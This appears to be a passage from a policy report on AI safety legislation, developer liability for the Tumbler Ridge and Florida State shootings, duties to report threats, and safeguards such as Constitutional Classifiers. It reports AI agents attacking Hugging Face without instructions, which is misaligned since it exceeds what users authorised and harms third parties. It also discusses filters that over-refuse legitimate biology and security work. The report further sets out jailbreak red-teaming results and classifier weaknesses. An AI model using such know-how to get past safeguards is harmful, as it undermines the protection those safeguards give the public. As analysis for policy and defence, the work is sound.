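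MONITOR would give officials the most discretion, and Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would improve on that approach only if the approval criteria were public and the regulator had to give reasons for refusing. Otherwise an official could delay one company's model and approve a rival's equally dangerous one. The four House members raised a similar concern when they asked Lutnick whether the department had judged every model by the same standard.

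The government could also block a release first and have a court quickly review the decision afterward. The model would stay offline during the review, so a mistake would cost the developer some weeks of sales, but the developer could get an unreasonable order overturned. None of the proposals seems to work quite this way, but this approach would answer much of the complaint about Fable 5 without requiring the government to win a lawsuit before acting.

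### State laws and the chances of passage

For most of 2026, it seemed that a federal law would pass only if it overrode the state ones. The discussion draft that came before FRONTIER would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would override a narrower set of laws, but ARI complained that the override had no end date. Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it as a set of uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Anthropic's draft would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the law.

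Opinion shifted during the autumn. A coalition including ARI, Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy both a federal regulator and Illinois's auditors. That is a real burden, but keeping the state laws also means that a weak federal law would do less damage.

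None of the three bills is close to passing. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that agreement in Congress is "elusive". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will control the next Congress, which should make it easier to get a bill to a vote. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to make it law.

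## Liability after an attack and duties to report threats

A court can make an AI developer pay damages for an attack even where no AI safety law exists. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that carelessly contributes to someone's injury owes that person compensation. One large judgment over a missing safeguard would give other developers a strong reason to install it. It is unclear how far this rule extends when a user commits the crime. That question is at issue in lawsuits over two mass shootings, none of which had reached trial by early December 2026.

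### What OpenAI knew before two shootings

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the accused man had asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, what ammunition went with it and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The College Fix reported that others see the chats as hundreds of questions about basic facts.

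OpenAI had much more warning about Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Its misuse-detection systems had flagged her account about eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she had discussed scenarios involving gun violence and that some of the safety team urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it considered a referral but decided her activity did not meet its threshold. It closed the account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

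The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar critically wounded, sued in British Columbia in March. Families of several victims sued in California in April, and witnesses brought 30 more suits around the start of September. Premier David Eby said OpenAI had prompted the new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press (2026), in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

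OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss the victims' cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. It argues that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court could affect how much OpenAI pays, because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at under C$500,000 per person and California has no such general cap.

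On 3 December the California judge ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December. The release will exclude conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep all the logs secret. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

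The widow of one victim of the Florida State University shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

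### Duty, breach and causation

To win a negligence case, a victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Each of these is harder to prove when someone else carried out the attack.

American courts are more willing to find that a company had a legal duty when it added to a danger than when it failed to protect strangers from someone else. A developer has arguably added to the danger if its chatbot tells a user when a building will be crowded, but it usually has no duty to warn anyone if it merely learns that a customer is dangerous.

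The law makes an exception for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could argue that a chatbot plays a similar role when a troubled teenager confides in it. The comparison is weak for most users, because no employee reads what they write, but it is stronger for Van Rootselaar because OpenAI's staff had discussed whether to report her.

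**Breach.** The developer breaches its duty if it takes less than reasonable care. Judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In its modern form, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is lower than the reduction in the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and an attack would cause $2 billion of damage. The developer should install the filter if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by more than 0.25 percentage points. For scams, a company could estimate that reduction from its own records. For a biological weapon, nobody has a good estimate of the probability, and a jury would have to choose one after an attack had made the danger look obvious.

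A company may be liable even if its competitors were just as careless. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owners for not having a working radio, even though most tugs had none. The court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, therefore already carry some legal weight.

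This could make Company A liable, even though its weak promise of an 80% refusal rate satisfied California's SB 53. If a user made a biological weapon with its model's help, the victims could show a jury that better filters were available and affordable.

To prove causation, the victim must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Uplift therefore matters in court. If the Florida gunman could have found the same facts about ammunition with a search engine, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's answers made no difference. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the province has to show that if OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, officers would have taken the report seriously, found legal grounds to act and kept a teenager from committing an attack eight months later. In its motions, OpenAI stresses the role of "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment,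 firearms regulation, and schools", which suggests that it may try to share the blame with them.

OpenAI can also argue that the shooter's decision to kill broke the chain of causation. That defence often works, but it usually fails if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after several burglaries can't simply blame the next burglar. Kierans and colleagues write that under nuclear law, plant operators likewise remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate.

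Liability will often depend on how foreseeable the crime was. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims against makers of violent games and films over a school shooting in Kentucky, because the makers could not have foreseen it. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they could not foresee such crimes in general, since they train models to refuse requests from would-be killers. OpenAI can still argue that nothing distinguished the Florida gunman from its many other users, but that argument is much weaker for Van Rootselaar.

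### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. In the United States, victims who allege a defective design often have to show that a safer one was feasible, and a competitor's better filter would be good evidence of that. They must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. The judges in *Meow Media* held that the ideas and images in games were not products. In the 2025 Character.AI case, the federal trial judge allowed product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. A missing filter would probably count as part of the design, but one sentence of bad advice might not.

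Victims will face fewer initial obstacles in the EU, where a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness, and a court can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker's liability is not reduced even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, which is important in misuse cases. The victim must still show that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and one successful misuse by a determined user may not prove that.

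Strict liability goes furthest because it makes a company pay for damage even if it took every precaution. Courts apply it to blasting rock with dynamite, for example, because they treat blasting as abnormally dangerous. American judges are unlikely to extend it to chatbots on their own, partly because chatbots are in common use. The rule as traditionally stated also excludes harm that a third party causes deliberately, so applying it to terrorism would probably require legislation.

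### Knowingly helping terrorists

The federal Anti-Terrorism Act also lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The injured person must be a US national, and a group that the government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation must have committed, planned or authorised the attack.

The Supreme Court read liability for aiding terrorism narrowly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman for the Islamic State had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms, recommended its posts and did too little to remove them. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the wrongdoing.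 The companies had treated the group much like other users, and nothing tied them closely to the attack.

An AI company would clearly not be liable merely for knowing that some terrorists use chatbots. The victims' case would be far stronger if its staff identified an account as belonging to one of Boko Haram's AI units and kept taking its subscription while the model advised on the next raid. The company would then know whom it was helping, and the help would concern a particular attack. Knowingly providing services to a designated group is also a federal crime. A company whose software flags the account but whose staff never look falls between these two cases. *Taamneh* gives that company a good defence, since the court found no duty in existing law to cut off customers who used the services for illicit ends. A statute that created such a duty could weaken the defence.

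A chatbot also assists a user more directly than a social network does, because it writes an answer for that user. This doesn't prove that any employee knew about the assistance, and judges have not settled whether a company "knows" everything its model has processed.

Neither shooting involved a designated foreign group, so those plaintiffs rely on other law. Florida is also investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would ordinarily need to find a guilty state of mind among the people who run OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that the state has subpoenaed the company about how it handles users' threats. In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal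 penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (The News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026)), perhaps because existing offences fit such cases badly.

Florida's civil suit may produce results sooner. It relies on consumer-protection law and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), accuses OpenAI of endangering children for profit. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against the company (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). An injunction could make safeguards compulsory before a jury awards any damages.

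### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a bomb manual on a forum, victims of a bomb built from it generally can't sue the forum for publishing the manual.

A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230, because the law also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and the developer built the model that generated the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have both said that it does not protect generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a hearing in 2023.

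Developers can reply that a model recombines text other people wrote, on the user's instructions. This argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it finds a flaw in a user's own design. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, but the natural reading of the statute favours the victims.

Section 230 may protect a company even less against a claim that it should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two rapists who used it to find victims. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because she was not trying to hold the site liable for publishing anything.

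OpenAI may still have a free-speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in Florida has told the court the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

### When a developer must call the police

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it may refer a user to the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The word "imminent" excludes many people who are considering violence but have not chosen a date or a target. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now refer an account like Van Rootselaar's. OpenAI could withdraw that promise. Eby has called for a national rule in Canada on when AI companies must report threats.

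Some duties to report already exist elsewhere:

- The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting is open to argument.
- In the United Kingdom, anyone who knows or believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence by withholding it without a reasonable excuse. An employee who reads a plot could be caught by this, but a filter that blocks one automatically has no beliefs.
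- American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but has no equivalent general duty for planned violence.

A wider duty would produce many false reports, because so few users plan an attack. If a service had 500 million users and 100 of them were planning an attack, software that correctly flagged 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 50,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 in 500 of the people flagged would be planning an attack. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the police would still receive about 500 innocent names along with the 90. Some of those 500 would be novelists, and some would be mentally ill people for whom a visit from armed officers is dangerous.

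Human review also reduces users' privacy. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their chats were. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI also faces lawsuits for reporting too little. Penalties for failing to report would probably lead companies to report more. American banks and other financial firms, which face similar pressure, file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year.

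Liability could also discourage companies from looking for dangerous users. A company that never looks can say it didn't know about them, while one that looks and misjudges a case leaves a record that victims' lawyers can use. A sensible law would avoid rewarding companies for not looking, for instance by requiring some monitoring and protecting companies that review a case properly and decide in good faith whether to report it.

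The duty to report could be fairly narrow, applying when a human reviewer concludes that a user poses a credible threat of serious violence, even if no date is known. Such a duty might have alerted police to Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because some of OpenAI's staff wanted to report her. It would not have led to a report about the Florida gunman if nobody at the company had noticed him.

### Two liability clauses

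Some proposals would replace parts of this case law with a statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models cause. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It counts harm from a single event or added up over any 12 months, so several smaller attacks might qualify together. It covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm.

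The bill covers misuse, and its supporting text gives help with a bioweapon as an example. A developer that releases an open-weight model would also be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered versions. But neither shooting comes close to the bill's threshold, so the victims would still depend on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This fits the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions to do so. The clause doesn't obviously cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with explosives, because the chatbot only answers the user, who then attacks a third party.

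A criminal who orders an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers is a harder case, because the agent acts against a third party but does what its user intended. Victims could recover if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer, but probably not if it meant unintended by the user. The act is still a discussion draft, so its sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence. As described, the clause is mainly about models that act on their own, and it may not cover misuse.

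In October, a House Democrat also proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What liability can and can't do

One clear advantage of liability over the safety laws in California and the EU is that legislatures don't have to know in advance which safeguards work or list the weapons covered. A jury can consider a pipe bomb as easily as a nerve agent. Lawsuits also bring out evidence, and the public may learn more about one failure from the Tumbler Ridge logs than it has from any company's safety framework.

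Strict liability would help most where victims can't get evidence about how a company designed and trained its model. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute overstates the problem when it calls proof of negligence an impossible burden because a few laboratories hold this evidence. Still, such disputes are slow and expensive. The bigger limitation of strict liability is that victims would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation, which is harder in many misuse cases. Plaintiffs could show every question a bomber asked and still be unable to prove that he would have failed without the answers.

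The threat of a lawsuit is also a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether an attack costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might demand better safeguards before selling cover. But they would have to price an event that has never happened, and in late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. The nuclear industry has insurance partly because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what it can owe. Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap does not limit the harm, so after a large enough accident either the public pays the rest or victims are left uncompensated for it.

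Ordinary negligence and product claims apply to developers of any size. Small developers have the most to fear from them, because the cost of defending one case could bankrupt them even if they won. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts startups and companies that build on someone else's model, and it voids contracts that would make them cover a frontier developer's losses. It offers less protection to a small company that releases a powerful model for download, since a single release could make the company responsible for strangers' altered versions for years.

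## The safeguards a developer can install and the promises behind them

After an attack, a developer may have to explain to a court or regulator why it used some safeguards and left out others. There are at least six kinds for a closed model, from editing the training data to checking customers' identities, and each misses something. The best documented is Anthropic's filter for its chatbots. In one test, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Its successor adds only about 1% to computing costs, so expense is a poor excuse for having no filter. The bigger drawback is that filters sometimes block legitimate work by scientists and security staff.

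Companies have promised since 2024 to use safeguards like these, but much of the wording is too vague to enforce, and a company can usually rewrite a promise it no longer wants to keep.

### One request and the layers it meets

A developer's first chance to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a nerve agent comes when it chooses the text for training the model. If it removes papers and web pages on making chemical weapons, the model may not know how to help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that this seems to work better against complex tasks, such as helping with a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have found everything harmful. Much of what a weapon-maker needs is also ordinary chemistry, which the developer wants the model to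 know. And a chatbot that can search the web may still find pages that its developer removed from the training data.

If the model does have the information, the next layer is refusal training, in which people rate the model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. Developers also write jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. This training works on most plainly worded requests, but raters make mistakes and disagree with each other, and no one can rate a reply to every possible wording. Refusal training alone is weak against people trying to get past it. In the test that produced the 86% figure, a Claude model with no other protection refused only 14% of the jailbreaks.

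If the man's wording gets past the refusal training, classifiers may still stop him. An input classifier checks his question before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. A third type, a probe, is a simple formula that uses the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Classifiers only screen for what their developers trained them to find. The ones in Anthropic's published tests cover CBRN weapons, so they would probably have missed Boko Haram's questions about why a raid had failed.

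Account monitoring starts after the conversation. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the software can be slower and more thorough, and can compare many conversations from one customer. Only this kind of check had much chance of catching the fake dating apps, where no single exchange looked wrong. Anthropic combines monitoring with rewards for people who report jailbreaks and with tips from threat-intelligence partners. When the company discovers a new jailbreak, it can generate similar ones and train a new classifier on them. But monitoring often catches misuse too late. By the time Anthropic banned the rocket-building cell in Yemen, the cell had a toolkit that ran without Claude.

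A ban also does little if the customer can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Identity checks make that harder, but they don't stop someone who borrows another person's passport or buys access from an illegal reseller, and they shut out some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

The strictest layer reserves the most dangerous abilities for customers the developer has vetted. Anthropic still divides its top model this way, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted customers. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Our would-be poisoner would probably not pass the vetting, but vetting is weaker against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory,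 who would have had excellent credentials, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

Developers combine these layers hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice the mistakes are related, because a wording that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next. A developer that multiplies the layers' failure rates in a report to a regulator is therefore probably overstating its protection.

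### What Constitutional Classifiers achieved

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which subjects the model may discuss. For example, the rules allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company had a language model write large numbers of example conversations, both permitted and prohibited. It then translated and reworded them for variety, added a pool of harmless questions, and trained the classifiers on the result. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and retrain the classifiers without waiting for examples from real criminals.

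Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, and counts 183 of them as active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions on CBRN weapons. The testers spent over 3,000 hours trying, and probably closer to 4,700. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. At roughly full detail, nobody got more than six answers.

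One report of an apparent success was due to a fault in the software around the classifiers. The software let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A regulator would miss this kind of mistake if it tested a classifier in a laboratory instead of the product customers use.

The prototype was too strict to sell, so Sharma and colleagues built a milder version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks they had kept out of its training. It cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

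The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. The older design judged the question and the answer separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when they were read together. The new design uses a classifier that reads both. This halved the rate of serious breaches but increased computation by half, so the final version first screens every exchange with a probe and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already calculated. It also tends to make different mistakes from the larger classifier, so the two work better together than two ordinary classifiers do.

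| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious breach if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious breach, after 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

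The final version is probably harder to break than the first generation, but the test was too small to be sure. Testers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If both systems were equally easy to break and the 14 breaches were spread randomly across all attempts, the new system would have about a one-in-seven chance of having one breach or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series, which makes the results harder to compare.

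Who does the testing also matters. In the bounty programme for the two-stage version, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The drop in refusals is also less impressive than the 87% reduction Anthropic reports. That percentage is correct when 0.05% is compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported in 2025, but the reduction is about a third when compared with the first-generation system as rebuilt for the comparison.

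More encouragingly, jailbreaks often make a model less capable, so an attacker who gets an answer may get a bad one. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. A novice might not notice the errors. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

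Figures from other developers are hard to compare with these. OpenAI also filters biology in two stages, but its first stage only checks whether a conversation is about biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, whereas Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models would have blocked 98.7% of the unsafe conversations from about 1,000 hours of red-teaming. OpenAI simulated the blocking afterwards, so the testers could not reword a blocked request and try again. Google DeepMind's researchers have described probes for Gemini that resemble Anthropic's.

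The companies test their filters with different questions, attackers and definitions of success, so OpenAI's 98.7% doesn't mean that its filter is better than an Anthropic filter that stopped 95.6% of jailbreaks. A law requiring "state of the art" filters would need somebody to run the same test on all of them.

### Half a million false alarms

Real cases are so rare that most alarms from a filter for weapons requests are false, as with software that looks for users planning a shooting. Suppose a service has a billion conversations, and in 100 of them somebody is trying to make a weapon of mass destruction. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would flag 99 real cases and about 500,000 other conversations.

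- Real attempts flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Harmless conversations flagged: 0.0005 × 999,999,900 ≈ 500,000

About one in 5,000 flagged conversations is a real attempt. For half of them to be real, the filter could wrongly flag at most one in ten million harmless conversations.

The 0.05% figure comes from Anthropic's month of testing on real traffic. It is only a rough guide to false alarms because it includes every refused query, even any that deserved refusal. It is also a rate per query, so a long conversation is more likely than a single query to set off the filter by mistake.

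How much false alarms matter depends on how the developer handles flagged conversations. If the chatbot declines to answer, half a million users in a billion conversations lose a reply, which most of them can tolerate. If a person spends two minutes reading each flagged conversation, the review takes nearly 17,000 hours. A service with a billion conversations a week would need more than 400 full-time reviewers to find 99 people.

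A law that orders developers to "detect" misuse should specify what they must do when an alarm goes off. It could reasonably require automatic blocking for every alarm, but human review makes more sense for accounts with other signs of danger, such as a stated wish to hurt people. Counting repeated alarms is of limited help in choosing those accounts, because false alarms cluster on the same users, such as a toxicologist who might set off the filter every working day.

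The 99% figure would also be hard to write into law, because a company can count the attempts its filter caught but generally doesn't know how many it missed. It can measure the catch rate only on attempts it already knows are attacks, such as those from its own testers. A statute that required developers to catch 99% of real weapons attempts would therefore impose a duty of result that nobody could check. A statute could instead require a minimum score on a regulator's secret set of test attacks. That score could be checked, and the test would be harder to game than China's, for which the company writes the questions.

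### What wrongful refusals cost

Refusals are spread unevenly across users, which the average of 0.05% doesn't show. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, while a virologist may ask about little else. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives two examples of legitimate research that involves dangerous material. Researchers have to grow a germ to develop a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A filter can't easily distinguish these researchers from someone pretending to be one.

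When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it strongly preferred blocking too much to blocking too little. It had found in its own tests that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. Constantin reports that the safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and handed them to an older, less capable model. Some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

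Sending a question to a weaker model does less harm than refusing to answer it, as long as the user knows about the switch. A doctor who thinks an answer came from the best model may trust it too much. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its approach within days of the launch, after critics said it was quietly downgrading certain requests.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that handovers fell by about 85%, with most of the benefit going to everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Riskier work in virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Such a large drop within two months suggests that much of the early blocking had added little safety. But the 85% counts only handovers, so it doesn't show whether dangerous questions also got through more often under the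 looser rules.

Security staff have the same problem as biologists, because finding a flaw in software takes the same work whether the finder means to fix it or exploit it. When a closed model refuses, a criminal can switch to an open-weight one. A hospital's security team may be limited to software its employer has approved, so an overcautious filter can hurt defenders more than attackers. On 1 September Anthropic said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

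Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If that is common, the developer with the strictest filter loses customers to developers with weaker ones, and some of the protection is lost. A binding law that applied to every frontier developer would remove most of that disadvantage, which is one of the better arguments for passing one.

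But a law that measured only blocked attacks would encourage every developer to do what Anthropic did in June. China's limit on wrongful refusals guards against this. A similar limit for frontier models would need harder test questions, written by working virologists and security engineers, because a filter can wrongly refuse very few ordinary requests and still make a model useless to them.

Vetted access could help these professionals, but it requires paperwork to prove who they are. A large drug company can easily provide this, but a two-person security firm or a university laboratory in a poor country may find it harder, even if its work is just as useful.

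### From Seoul to the current frameworks

In most places, no law requires developers to install any particular safeguard, but some companies have made promises. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to define what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

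This is a strong promise if read literally, but each company decides for itself what is intolerable. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework.

A typical framework consists of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must use stronger filters and protect the model better against theft. Such a rule led Anthropic to put Constitutional Classifiers on a product for the first time in 2025, because it could not rule out that a new model had reached the threshold. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the company's policy as one of the few constraints on any AI company. Critics already worried that companies would drop these policies when they mattered most.

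The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

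These grades assess documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also reflect only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The benchmark is demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. Still, a framework's wording matters a great deal where the law holds a company to it, as SB 53 does in California.

### Which promises a court could enforce

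Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. The table uses invented examples to show how such wording would affect a prosecutor.

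| Promise | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|
| We will publish a risk report with every new frontier model | The company released a model without a report |
| We will not release a model if outside testers find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours | The testers found one in time, and the company released the model anyway |
| We will apply appropriate safeguards if a risk becomes severe | The risk was severe and the safeguards were inappropriate, though the framework defines neither word |
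| We may consider pausing development | Nothing would count as a breach, because the company promised nothing |

The first two promises are enforceable as written, but companies have the most reason to avoid the second. It closely resembles the promise that exposed Company B to a penalty under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

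Some frameworks don't say clearly who decides. A promise that "we" will pause means more if a named officer can order the pause over the chief executive's objection. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Without a named decision-maker, investigators may struggle to find out after an incident whether anyone made the decision the framework required.

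Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This is defensible for a single model, since withholding an ability that criminals can get elsewhere achieves little. But if every company reasons this way, all of them can use one careless release to justify releasing similarly risky models.

### Anthropic's two decisions about pausing

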